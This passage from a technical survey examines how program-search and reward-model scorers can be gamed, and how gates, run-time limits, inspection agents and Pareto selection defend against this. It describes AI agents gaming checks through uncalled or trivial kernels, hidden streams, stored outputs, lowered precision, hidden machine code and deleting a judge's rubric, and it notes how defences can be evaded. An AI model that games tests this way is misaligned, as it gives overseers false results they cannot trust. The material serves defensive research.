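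*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes six tricks for avoiding the work of writing a useful kernel. For example, a program may define a kernel and never call it, put it behind a condition that never holds, or use it only to copy an output that the library has already computed. The scorer traces the code from its entry point to check whether it refers to a kernel at all. This catches a kernel that nothing calls, but misses one behind a condition that never holds, because that kernel still counts as reachable. GPT-5 therefore reads the code as well, with instructions that list the known tricks and include a category for new ones. The paper reports no exploit rates.

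*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks the same thing by running the program. Its harness records which kernels start and treats a candidate as incorrect if none does. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a different type of AI chip, gives credit for speed only when the harness observes the submitted kernel running on the chip. This check would catch a kernel that never runs because its condition is never met, but not one that runs and merely copies an output that has already been computed.

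*Dr. Kernel* is one of the few kernel projects to measure the effect of a single check. With the check on, the share of hacked answers on one set of KernelBench tasks fell from about 20% to 3% during training. With it off, in a separate comparison using a smaller model, performance stopped improving after about 50 training steps. However, like Tarek and Beheshti, Liu and colleagues seem to have counted hacks with the same check they used in training, so they may have missed other exploits.

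Their model did learn to launch kernels, but sometimes trivial ones. In one case, its kernel took up 0.014% of the program's GPU time, and the library did the rest. Liu and colleagues responded with a new metric, the share of GPU time spent in the candidate's own kernels, and gave correct programs

reward = 1 + speedup + share.

The share can outweigh the speedup, although they argue that the speedup dominates because the share can't exceed 1. A program that runs as fast as the reference with a share near zero earns 2.0, while one that runs at 0.8 times the reference speed with a share of 0.86 earns 2.66. The metric still worked as intended in their experiments. Together with a filter that discarded training examples with a low share, it substantially increased the proportion of kernels that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference.

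### A physical limit on run time

The checks so far all depend on running the candidate or reading its code. The limit in the SOL-ExecBench score comes from the problem and the chip, so a candidate can't influence it. Lin and colleagues calculate it as

T_SOL = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

A kernel can't finish until the chip has done the necessary arithmetic and moved the necessary data, so its minimum runtime is the longer of those two times. In one example, a kernel moves about 126 megabytes and does 427 operations per byte, or about 54 billion in total. Moving the data at 8 terabytes per second takes about 0.016 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so the minimum runtime is about 0.06 milliseconds.

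Lin and colleagues investigate any run time below the limit. This should work well against a kernel that hides all its work on another stream, because the timer then records little more than the time needed to launch the kernel. On a large problem, that is far less than the minimum time the arithmetic needs. This check also requires no knowledge of the trick, whereas most of the other defences target known exploits.

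But the limit exposes only impossibly fast times. With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that really takes 100 microseconds but reports 55 scores 0.91 without being flagged. A search that discards results below the limit would still favour exploits that report times just above it. The limit also doesn't test whether the output is correct.

A result below the limit doesn't prove cheating, either. The calculation uses the sizes of the arrays, not their values, so a kernel that legitimately takes advantage of repeated or constant values may beat it. Lin and colleagues therefore review both the calculation and the kernel when a result falls below the limit. They don't report how many exploits the limit caught, or whether it caught any that the other defences missed.

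### Tests inside a whole framework

Another approach is to put the kernel into the software that would use it and measure the whole system. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) draws 31 tasks from changes that developers had accepted into PyTorch and two systems for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. Each candidate kernel replaced the developers' version. It had to pass the project's unit tests, which check the kernel by itself, and it could not lower the accuracy of the AI model that used it or slow that model by more than about 2%.

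Five language models attempted every task. Of the 155 attempts, 67 passed all the unit tests, but only 29 succeeded overall. The extra tests therefore rejected more than half of the kernels that had passed the unit tests.

One generated kernel added partial results in parallel, in an order that varied from run to run, and rounded them differently from the developers' version. Each error was tiny, and the kernel passed every unit test. But the model used the kernel in dozens of layers and over thousands of steps, so the errors accumulated and the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell. Huang and colleagues argue that no tolerance set for the kernel alone can reliably prevent this, because the acceptable error depends on the model around it. Their argument applies directly to lowered precision, the most common exploit in NVIDIA's count.

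Huang and colleagues also argue that whole-system tests block the other exploits. A separate program measures the time from sending a request to receiving the reply, so work on a hidden stream either adds to that time or finishes too late, which makes the reply wrong. A stored output soon becomes wrong because the inputs keep changing. The candidate can't replace the timing functions because they run in another process.

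The argument is persuasive, but the experiment didn't include attempts to exploit the system or a count of exploits. The examples of rejected kernels contain ordinary mistakes, such as unnecessary computation and careless rounding. The experiment also didn't include a long search that kept the highest-scoring kernels, so it provides little evidence about what such a search would find. Whole-system tests also probably give a search a much weaker signal than timing the kernel alone, because one kernel may account for only a small part of the total time.

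### Code inspection by a second agent

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* has the most relevant figures on code inspection, from a program search system called Vesper, although the task was geometry. Candidates had to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result is 2.634.

Each search had a budget of 40 million tokens. Some of the agents that wrote programs could consult a database of past attempts. The table shows the share of programs that the inspecting agent flagged as exploits, and the best valid score from two runs with and without inspection.

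| Model | Past attempts available | Flagged | Best with inspection | Best without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Inspection clearly changed what the scorer accepted. Without it, the highest recorded score in the GPT-5.2-Codex searches was more than 10 billion. But the best valid score was never higher with inspection than without it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* concludes that inspection helped the stronger model, but these scores don't support that conclusion. Inspection may have hurt more than it helped, since it left fewer tokens for writing programs. With only two runs per setting, small differences in the scores mean little.

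After the search, the researchers excluded scores above 3 from the "without" column. They could have used an even lower cutoff, because the circles' areas can't add up to more than 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88, and any higher score is false. Like the limit on a kernel's run time, this test takes almost no compute. It would have removed the most extreme exploits during the search, but only inspection or a better scorer could catch an exploit that reported 2.64.

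The inspector's accuracy is also unknown, because the researchers don't report a human review of the programs it flagged or passed. Some agents in NVIDIA's study hid compiled machine code in text strings, which defeated any review of the source code.

### Measuring one check at a time

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) comes closest to measuring what each added check contributes. Two language models inspected the 453 kernels that had beaten a corrected baseline and passed hidden tests with four kinds of input. Both models flagged the same six kernels, of which four were real exploits and two were legitimate kernels specialised for particular array sizes. The four exploits relied on fixed features of the benchmark, such as its array dimensions, which the hidden tests didn't vary.

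*KernelBench-Verified* takes this as evidence that the hidden tests already caught most exploits that depend on the test inputs. But the figure of four understates the number of bad kernels. One judge alone flagged eight more that used incorrect algebra but stayed within the error tolerance. These may not have been attempts to cheat, but a scorer should reject them too. Counting them brings the total to 12, or 2.6% of the kernels that passed every earlier check.

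*EvilGenie*, which covers general programming tasks, found that a language model judge was very effective at detecting clear cases of cheating and that held-out tests added very little. The two results may be compatible, because a second check can add only what the first one missed. Held-out tests that look valuable as a first check will therefore seem nearly redundant after a good judge has caught the clear cases.

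None of these kernel studies adds checks one at a time to the same search and reports the exploit rate after each addition. NVIDIA's count groups exploits by type, not by the defence that caught them. If the roughly 4,060 submissions still exist, the team could run each defence separately on all of them to see which defences overlap and whether the physical limit catches anything the others miss. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects 15 publicly reported KernelBench exploits that could serve as further test cases.

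Replaying old submissions would still not show how agents adapt to a new check. Agents that can no longer hide work on another stream, for example, may turn to stored outputs or lower precision. To measure this, researchers would have to repeat the whole search after adding each check.

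## Whether pass marks or Pareto selection remove the trade-offs

A pass mark removes only some of the trades that a weighted sum allows. It stops a candidate from making up for a failing score with speed, but a candidate that passes can still trade any quality above the mark for speed. Pareto selection never adds metrics together, so it sets no rate for trading one against another. However, it keeps any candidate that scores higher than all others on a single metric, and exploits often score that way.

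### How gates work

The simplest gate is hard rejection. The scorer runs the check first and, if a candidate fails, gives it a score so low that the search won't build on it. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests −10,000 or −100,000 for programs that don't run or that break a safety policy, and states that AlphaEvolve ignores such programs. Checks for known tricks can work the same way. To counter reward hacking, Google Cloud recommends rejecting programs that contain commands for reaching the operating system or running text as code. It also recommends running each program twice on the same input to see whether the output changes, and suspecting stored answers if a run finishes in microseconds. The timing check suits only slower tasks, because a legitimate program can sort a short list in microseconds.

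A designer can also optimise one metric and set limits on the rest:

maximise m₁, subject to m₂ ≥ c₂, …, mₙ ≥ cₙ.

In an example from Google Cloud, a program that manages stock is scored on the share of products in stock. If the inventory exceeds a budget, the scorer returns a large negative value instead. This removes the weights, but the designer has to choose the budget. Google Cloud notes that choosing it may take several experiments with different limits, each of which is a full search.

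A conditioned reward gives credit for one metric only to candidates that pass a check on another. With a pass mark of c on the first metric, for example,

score = m₁ + m₂ if m₁ ≥ c, and m₁ otherwise.

A failing candidate keeps its credit for the first metric, so the search can still tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

But a condition on each answer still lets a model get some answers wrong in exchange for higher rewards on others. The gated reward in the experiments on answer length gave 1 for a short correct answer, 0.5 for a long correct one and nothing for a wrong one. Under that rule, a model that always gives short answers and is right half the time averages 0.50, more than the 0.455 averaged by a model that always gives long answers and is right 91% of the time. A program search can have the same problem if the scorer rewards speed separately on every test a program passes. Applying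 the gate once, to the program's results as a whole, prevents this.

A gate works well for the three sorting programs if it includes the right checks. Suppose the scorer requires full marks on the tests and at least 0.8 on held-out quality. C fails the first requirement with a score of 0.20, and B fails the second with 0.10. That leaves only A, the honest program, which wins whatever the weights on speed and memory. If the scorer requires only full marks on the tests, B also passes and beats A on both speed and memory.

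### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose a fourth program, D, takes shortcuts. It passes all the tests and uses as much memory as A, but it sorts only 80% of the held-out lists correctly, compared with 90% for A. Its speed score is 0.62, compared with 0.60 for A. A beats D by 0.775 to 0.755 when the four metrics have equal weights, but D wins when speed is the objective and both gates apply.

Extra quality above the pass mark adds nothing to the score, so giving it up for even a tiny gain in speed raises the score. A pass mark can therefore permit a worse trade than a weighted sum would, although it limits how much quality can be lost. The GPU kernel agents that lowered precision within the error tolerance made the same kind of trade.

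Slack in a check is sometimes harmless. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) applies Sakana AI's program search framework to the circle-packing problem that Vesper also attempted. The checker tolerated errors of up to one millionth, and the best solution used some of that slack. Lange and colleagues made the solution exact by shrinking every radius by 0.00000001, which reduced the sum of the radii only slightly, to 2.6359828. A separate search with an exact checker needed more samples and reached 2.6359777. They conclude that a search can use a relaxed check and repair the result afterwards. This works for circle packing because the repair is easy, but there is no similarly easy repair for a program that sorts one list in five wrongly.

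Designers often have to guess the pass mark. For the sorting programs, a mark of 0.95 on held-out quality would reject all three, and a mark of 0.10 would admit B. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) trains a model subject to a minimum level of helpfulness, which it sets 70% of the way from the original model's score to that of a greedy alternative. Nothing about the task favors 70% over 60% or 80%.

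Measurement error also causes some programs to pass or fail when they shouldn't. If the pass mark is 0.8 and the scorer uses 20 held-out lists, a program that sorts 90% of all lists correctly has about a 4% chance of failing, and one that sorts only 70% correctly has about a 24% chance of passing.

Strict pass marks can also leave a search without guidance. Suppose the starting program has five bugs, and each edit has a one in ten chance of fixing the next one. If the scorer gives partial credit and the search keeps each improvement, it needs about 50 candidates on average to fix all five. If the scorer rejects everything short of a full pass, one edit has to fix all five, which at the same odds would happen once in 100,000 candidates.

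### Soft penalties and partial credit

Google Cloud recommends partial credit for this reason. It says a program that passes four out of five tests should score 0.8, and even hard limits should be penalties that grow with the distance from an acceptable solution. But its guide to reward hacking warns that such penalties may not stop the search from breaking a limit when doing so raises the total score. The guide that recommends these graded penalties also suggests a score of −10,000 as an effective way to stop reward hacking.

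The conflict comes from the size of the penalty. A penalty stops the search from breaking a limit only if its weight exceeds the highest ratio of gain to violation that any candidate can achieve. If skipping 1% of the records raises the speed score by 0.3, a penalty proportional to the share skipped needs a weight above 30. The ratio can be very high for small violations, and a designer rarely knows it before the search finds the trick.

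A score with two levels avoids most of the conflict. With performance measured from 0 to 1, a designer could use

score = 1 + performance, if the candidate passes every check,

score = share of checks passed, otherwise.

Every candidate that passes then outranks every candidate that fails, regardless of speed, and the search can still distinguish a program that passes four checks from one that passes none.

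But partial credit can guide a search towards an exploit as easily as towards an honest solution. With five tests, a program that stores the answer to one of them scores 0.2, and each additional stored answer adds 0.2. The search can therefore reach B, which passes every test, in small steps. Partial credit on held-out lists is harder to earn this way, because the program doesn't have those answers to store.

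ShinkaEvolve uses a hard gate. Its scorer returns a correctness flag along with the metrics, according to Sakana AI's package documentation, *ShinkaEvolve*. Tessl's *shinka setup*, a guide for setting up new tasks, describes adding a candidate to the archive only if it is valid. The search draws its parents from that archive, so it evolves only from correct programs. The user supplies the first program. If that program already works, the search doesn't have to improve a long series of failing candidates to reach a valid one. A hard gate is much riskier without a working program to start from.

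### Upper limits on rewards

Researchers training language models have also used limits to stop a model from pursuing a metric too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched the real reply, and another whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of quality and variety stood in for true quality.

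When Moskovitz and colleagues trained the model on either reward alone, true quality rose at first and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point. The two rewards were also correlated, so the safe limit for one could depend on the other. To test this, they combined the results of their runs and estimated the true quality for each pair of reward values. The best pair differed from the two limits they had found separately, and training with that pair as the limits worked better.

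This shows that limits set one metric at a time can be wrong, but the experiment covered only one pair of rewards, so it doesn't show how the limits change as the correlation gets stronger.

To hold the rewards near their limits, the researchers replaced fixed weights with weights that change during training. The model maximises

v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂),

where v₀ measures how close it stays to the original model, v₁ and v₂ are its average rewards, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the limits. The training procedure raises μ₁ while the first reward is below its limit and lowers it once the reward is above. In the most successful version, the weights could become negative, so overshooting a limit cost the model something. A version that treated the limits only as minimums did slightly worse, and its intent reward kept rising past the limit.

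Both versions beat training with fixed weights, even though the fixed weights came from the best of ten trial runs. But limits set only 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and designers often guess such limits. Finding the right limits also required measuring true quality repeatedly.

The nearest equivalent in a program search is to cap the credit for a metric. Suppose the scorer counts any speed or memory score above 0.6 as 0.6. A's lead over B then grows from 0.025 to 0.20 with equal weights. A also wins, by 0.75 to 0.67, under the weights that previously favored B (0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1). However, making A faster no longer raises its score.

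Moskovitz and colleagues tried something similar. They maximised the sum of the rewards while keeping each below its limit, and this did worse than their other two constrained versions. They attribute the result to unstable training caused by the changing weights, and a fixed cap has no changing weights.

Later work has addressed several weaknesses of constrained training, including that its limits usually apply to averages. Safe RLHF, for example, maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold, so a model can meet the limit and still give a few very harmful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors that require the limit to hold with high confidence or that constrain the whole distribution of harm.

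The changing weights can also make training oscillate, so the average over the whole run may satisfy the limits when the final model doesn't. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, reduce the oscillation by predicting the next update and correcting for it. They prove that the final model is at or near the best solution, depending on how closely the training matches their assumptions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when a limit is broken.

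*IR³* (2026) sets a ceiling on estimated reward hacking and raises the penalty whenever the estimate exceeds it. This method depends on recognising the hacking.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that Moskovitz and colleagues' method keeps a model too close to its starting point. They instead penalise only answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their tests, the reward model agreed with a stronger one on 76% of comparisons between familiar answers but only 58% of those between unfamiliar ones.

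### An optimiser that deleted the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an early prototype in which a language model rated codebases from 1 to 5. In a prompt search, an optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human reviewers. The selection rule accepted as an improvement a rewrite that replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge began returning prose with no ratings in it.

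The harness treated each missing rating as a 3. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The selection rule therefore chose the empty prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem. A gate that required every reply to contain its ratings would have rejected this prompt with almost no downside.

Wahi's later system gives mechanical checks the power of veto. A second language model reviews each proposed change to a prompt, but its approval can't override a mechanical rejection. If M is 1 when a change passes the mechanical checks and T is 1 when the reviewer approves, the system applies the change only if

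M = 1 and T = 1.

It then runs the new prompt and reverses the change if the pass rate on the training cases falls. The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still specifies the same output format. An optimiser can learn wording that persuades a reviewer, but it can't use wording to get around a limit of five edits.

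The evidence for the system is modest. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, the gates rejected or reversed 13 changes, six of them for ordinary falls in the pass rate. The 13 also include the placeholder, which, by Wahi's own account, the prototype's selection rule had accepted. Wahi didn't run the same optimisation without the gates for comparison.

Mechanical checks can also reject correct answers. In a contract review task, the passage an AI agent extracted had to overlap with the reference passage by at least 50%. Agents failed if they quoted only the important sentence without the standard wording around it, although human reviewers considered their answers correct.

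One of the system's most useful checks is an upper limit on the score an honest agent can get. By accident, a set of 47 contract cases included one that required the agent to report a single full stop as a fatal violation. No honest agent would do this, but some agents passed all 47 because they had found files with the expected answers. Without access to the files, the same agent scored 68.1%. Wahi now adds impossible cases deliberately, and a perfect score triggers an audit. It is safer to check the impossible case itself, because an agent that cheated on it could fail another case and avoid the audit.

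### What Pareto selection keeps

Pareto selection removes a candidate only if another dominates it, meaning the other does at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. The sorting programs compare as follows.

| Pair | First program is better on | Second program is better on |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Held-out quality | Speed, memory |
| A and C | Tests, held-out quality | Speed, memory |
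| B and C | Tests | Memory, held-out quality |

Pareto selection keeps all three programs because none dominates another. To dominate C, a program would have to at least match its memory score, no matter how badly C does on everything else.

The choice of metrics also affects which programs survive. With only tests and held-out quality, A dominates both B and C. Adding speed returns both to the Pareto front. With tests, speed and memory but no held-out quality, B dominates A, so the search discards A, the honest program.

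Apart from exact ties, adding a metric never removes a candidate from the Pareto frontier, because a candidate that beats each rival on some metric still does after the designer adds another. With gates, by contrast, each new check can only reject more candidates. The multiplication argument for independent checks therefore doesn't apply to Pareto selection, which can only become more lenient as metrics are added.

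### How the frontier grows

The frontier can grow very quickly. Suppose 1,000 candidates have unrelated scores on two metrics, with no ties. Rank them from best to worst on the first metric. The candidate in position k stays on the frontier only if it beats all k − 1 candidates above it on the second metric, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected size of the frontier is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5.

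For more metrics, let F(n, d) be the expected number of undominated candidates among n candidates with d metrics. The same reasoning gives

F(n, d) = F(1, d − 1)/1 + F(2, d − 1)/2 + … + F(n, d − 1)/n,

with F(n, 1) = 1. The table shows the results for 1,000 candidates.

| Number of metrics | Expected candidates on the frontier |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

With ten unrelated metrics, Pareto selection rejects less than a quarter of the candidates. The frontier is smaller when metrics tend to rise together and larger when they conflict. If every gain in speed reduces quality by the same amount, no candidate dominates another and all 1,000 stay. This is a problem for the counter-metric argument, because the conflicts that penalize an exploit in a weighted sum also prevent other candidates from dominating it.

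Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to use three to five metrics, and suggests combining or dropping some if there are more. With too many, almost every program comes out ahead on at least one metric, and the search spends most of its time improving programs that excel on trivial or noisy ones. Google Cloud also warns that scoring five benchmarks separately led to overfitting. The growth of the frontier may help explain this, since a program that fits one benchmark unusually well can survive without doing well on the others, but this is a guess because Google Cloud doesn't publish the experiment.

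### GEPA's frontier of test cases

GEPA, a prompt optimiser, appears to contradict this advice, because it keeps a separate score for every test case and benefits from doing so. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe how it chooses a parent:

1. For each validation case, GEPA finds the highest score so far and every prompt that achieved it.
2. It collects these prompts and removes any that another in the collection dominates.
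3. It picks a parent at random, with a probability proportional to the number of cases on which the prompt has the top score.

The researchers compared this rule with two others on four tasks, all using Qwen3 8B. The starting prompts scored an average of 48.8%. Always building on the single best prompt raised this to 54.9%, keeping the best four prompts raised it to 54.0%, and GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3%. On a test of following instructions, building only on the best prompt lowered the score from 36.9% to 30.4%, while GEPA raised it to 38.6%.

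Two features of GEPA probably explain why it can handle hundreds of separate scores. The search rarely builds on a prompt that scores best on only one case, and it returns the prompt with the best average score. The separate scores affect only which prompts the search tries to improve. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that the final choice still assumes that gains on the validation cases carry over to unseen ones.

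*Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which keeps a program only while it solves cases that the other programs on its list don't. Programs that solve more of these cases become parents more often. The rule removes near-duplicates, but it would especially favor a program that passes a difficult case by returning a stored answer.

All the scores in GEPA measure the same quality on different cases. The rule offers much less protection when the scores measure different things. On the four metrics in the sorting example, counting ties, A leads on tests and held-out quality, B on tests and speed, and C on speed and memory, so the rule would make each program a parent a third of the time. Agrawal and colleagues designed the rule to escape dead ends in a search, and they compared task performance without counting exploits.

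The benefits of variety don't require a Pareto frontier either. ShinkaEvolve can favour parents that have high scores and few offspring so far. Lange and colleagues found that a search that always used the best program as the parent stalled, while this method kept improving results.

### Compromises that a weighted sum can't reach

Pareto selection and gates can select compromises that no set of weights would choose, which is their one clear advantage over weighted sums.

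| Program | Quality | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Z | 0.20 | 1.00 |

If quality has a weight of w and speed has a weight of 1 − w, the scores are

X = 0.20 + 0.80w,

Y = 0.55,

Z = 1.00 − 0.80w.

X scores at least 0.60 when w is 0.5 or more, and Z scores at least 0.60 when w is 0.5 or less. Y never has the highest score, although neither X nor Z dominates it and many users would prefer it to both. On a graph of quality against speed, Y lies below the straight line from X to Z. A weighted sum can select only candidates that a rubber band stretched around all the points would touch, so changing the weights switches the selection from X to Z without ever selecting Y.

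Pareto selection keeps Y along with the other two. A gate that requires a quality of at least 0.5 can choose Y, because it is the fastest program that passes. Both methods can therefore select a compromise that no weights would pick, which matters when good compromises are hard to build and the available ones fall short of the line between the specialists. This doesn't particularly favor honest programs, since a cheating program can also be such a compromise.

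Designers can combine the two methods by using gates to remove candidates that don't do the task and Pareto selection to compare the rest. Keeping a metric in the comparison after using it as a gate helps. If the gates require full marks on the tests and at least 0.8 on held-out quality, A and D both pass. If the scorer then compares only speed and memory, D dominates A, and the scorer discards A, the better program. If it also compares held-out quality, both remain, and whoever chooses the final program can see that D scores 0.10 lower on quality and only 0.02 higher on speed.

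## Whether a stronger search finds candidates that pass every check

A joint false-pass rate describes a flawed candidate picked at random, but a search keeps the candidates that score highest. If three independent checks together pass one flawed candidate in 8,000, the chance that at least one of n flawed candidates gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/8,000)ⁿ.

| Flawed candidates tried | Chance of at least one joint false pass | Expected number of joint false passes |
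|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.0125 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 0.125 |
| 10,000 | 71% | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 12.5 |

Checks that are good enough to filter a large set of candidate programs can still be too weak to pick the best one, because a single flawed candidate that passes can win the search. Suppose a tenth of all candidates are sound and always pass, and only about 0.1% of those that pass are flawed. That percentage is the same whether the search tries 1,000 candidates or 100,000. But if any flawed candidate that passes outscores every sound one, the winner is flawed 11% of the time after 1,000 candidates and almost always after 100,000.

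*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies a milder case, in which a language model keeps writing solutions to a programming problem until one passes the unit tests. More attempts make a pass more likely but don't make a passing solution more likely to be right, so accuracy has a ceiling however many attempts are allowed. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. A program search keeps going after the first pass and ranks the candidates that pass, so its accuracy can fall as well as level off.

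*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) replayed 600 logged searches on five tasks. In a transaction scheduling task, the best program scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer accepted it. The paper remarks that one finds such exploits by taking the maximum over many runs. A check that counted the transactions would have rejected every program that left some out, so a longer search would not have gotten one through.

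### Sum or product

The table assumes each candidate is drawn independently, but an evolutionary search builds on earlier candidates. Suppose each check takes about 20 tries to beat. If the search has to beat three checks in a single attempt, it needs about 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 tries. If it can beat the first, keep that trick and move on to the next, it needs about 20 + 20 + 20 = 60. A fourth check then adds about 20 tries instead of about 152,000.

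The costs add up only if the scorer reveals partial progress, for example by reporting each check separately, and the search keeps candidates that have beaten only some of the checks. The old trick also has to survive the edit that beats the next check. Suppose each earlier trick survives such an edit with probability s. Three checks then take

20 + 20/s + 20/s²

tries. That is 60 if tricks always survive, 140 if they survive half the time, and 8,420 if they survive one time in 20.

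This complicates the advice to use unrelated metrics. If two checks are unrelated, a trick that beats one is unlikely to interfere with a trick that beats the other, so a search can find the tricks one at a time and keep them all. Metrics that conflict are a better defence, because beating one tends to undo the trick that beat the other. And if a single trick in the harness beats every check, as happened with some GPU kernels, the search takes 20 tries however many checks there are.

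AlphaEvolve comes close to meeting the conditions for a sum. It usually puts scores in its prompts, and it keeps the best program on each metric. A hard gate that returns only pass or fail would hide partial progress from the search, but it would do so for legitimate candidates too. A gate also blocks only the routes that pass through failing candidates. A search that starts from a sound program can replace its legitimate parts with shortcuts one at a time, and every intermediate version may pass.

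An experiment could test whether each extra check adds to the search effort or multiplies it. Researchers would run the same search with one, two and three checks, use a separate method to identify exploits, and count the candidates tried before the first exploit that passes every check. The effort is additive if the count rises by a similar amount with each check, and multiplicative if it rises by a similar factor. Repeating the searches with only a joint result would show how much the separate feedback from each check helped. Researchers could also examine each exploit's ancestors, which should have passed the checks one after another if the effort is additive.

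How a search spends its budget should also matter. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) varied the number of runs and the number of iterations per run for three search strategies on five tasks. The best split depended on the strategy, the task and the total budget, and on one task the strategy that looked worst with one run was the best with forty. They compared scores, but the same design could be used to measure how often exploits appear. Exploits found by chance should turn up about as often in many short runs as in a few long ones, while exploits that build up over many iterations should be more common in long runs.

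### The real share of a gain

Metrics without pass marks need a different calculation. Suppose each of k metrics equals the true goal G plus an error, every error has variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Rearranged, the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges gives the error of their average a variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the goal and the errors follow bell curves and the errors are unrelated to the goal, the share of an observed gain that is real is the goal's variance divided by the total variance of the average. When the goal's variance is also σ², this is

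1 / (1 + ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

| Metrics averaged | Real share, independent errors | Real share, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Four independent metrics are a large improvement on one. But if the metrics have errors with a correlation of 0.5, for instance because they rely on the same evidence, no number of them can do better than two independent ones.

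In this model, a stronger search always helps. The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100,000 about 4.4. The winner's true quality rises from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations with one metric, and from 2.9 to 3.9 with four independent metrics. Starting from 1,000 candidates and one metric, using four metrics therefore improves true quality almost as much as trying a hundred times as many candidates.

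Real proxies can behave much worse than proxies with bell-curve errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers and a larger one, treated as the ground truth, to score the winners. As the selection got stricter, the larger model's score first rose and then fell, and bell-curve errors alone can't produce that fall.

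Optimizing an imperfect reward harder doesn't always lower the true reward, though. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simple agents on imperfect rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids and tree-shaped mazes. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They also derived an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall.

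### Rare but enormous errors

Whether true quality falls depends largely on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers selecting an ever smaller share of top scorers on one metric whose error is independent of the goal. With bell-curve errors, the metric slowly becomes less informative among the top scorers, but higher scores still tend to mean higher quality. If quality has an upper limit and errors follow an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common, further selection eventually stops improving true quality.

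Power-law errors have a much heavier tail, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible. If quality has an upper limit, the selected candidate's true quality rises at first as the search gets stronger, then falls back to the average of an unselected candidate. By then, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, and such errors are as common among bad candidates as among good ones.

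Quality can have a heavy tail too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if outstanding candidates are more common than enormous errors, the metric remains an excellent guide however strict the selection. In one of their examples, errors have the heavier tail, but selecting by the metric does harm only when it keeps about one candidate in four million. A scorer could therefore work well in every trial run but fail in a much longer search.

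El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on selection. If r is the correlation between metric and goal, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share than

√(1/r² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.99, a designer can select the top 14%, but selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the equal-variance example, a designer with k independent metrics can select the top 1/√k, so selecting the top 1% would take 10,000 metrics. The limit is probably too strict for many tasks. In the example where harm appeared at one in four million, the limit would have stopped selection at one in 256.

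Averaging metrics does little to prevent large errors when the errors have heavy tails. If an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, it exceeds 10 once in 1,000 candidates. The average of four independent errors exceeds 10 mainly when one of them exceeds 40, which happens roughly once in 16,000 candidates. A search can offset this by trying 16 times as many candidates. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, averaging four metrics makes an error of four standard deviations about 50 billion times rarer.

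Using the lowest of the four metrics works much better in this example, because all four errors would have to exceed 10 at once, which would happen once in a trillion candidates. That figure holds only if the errors are independent, and an exploit that inflates all four metrics would still succeed.

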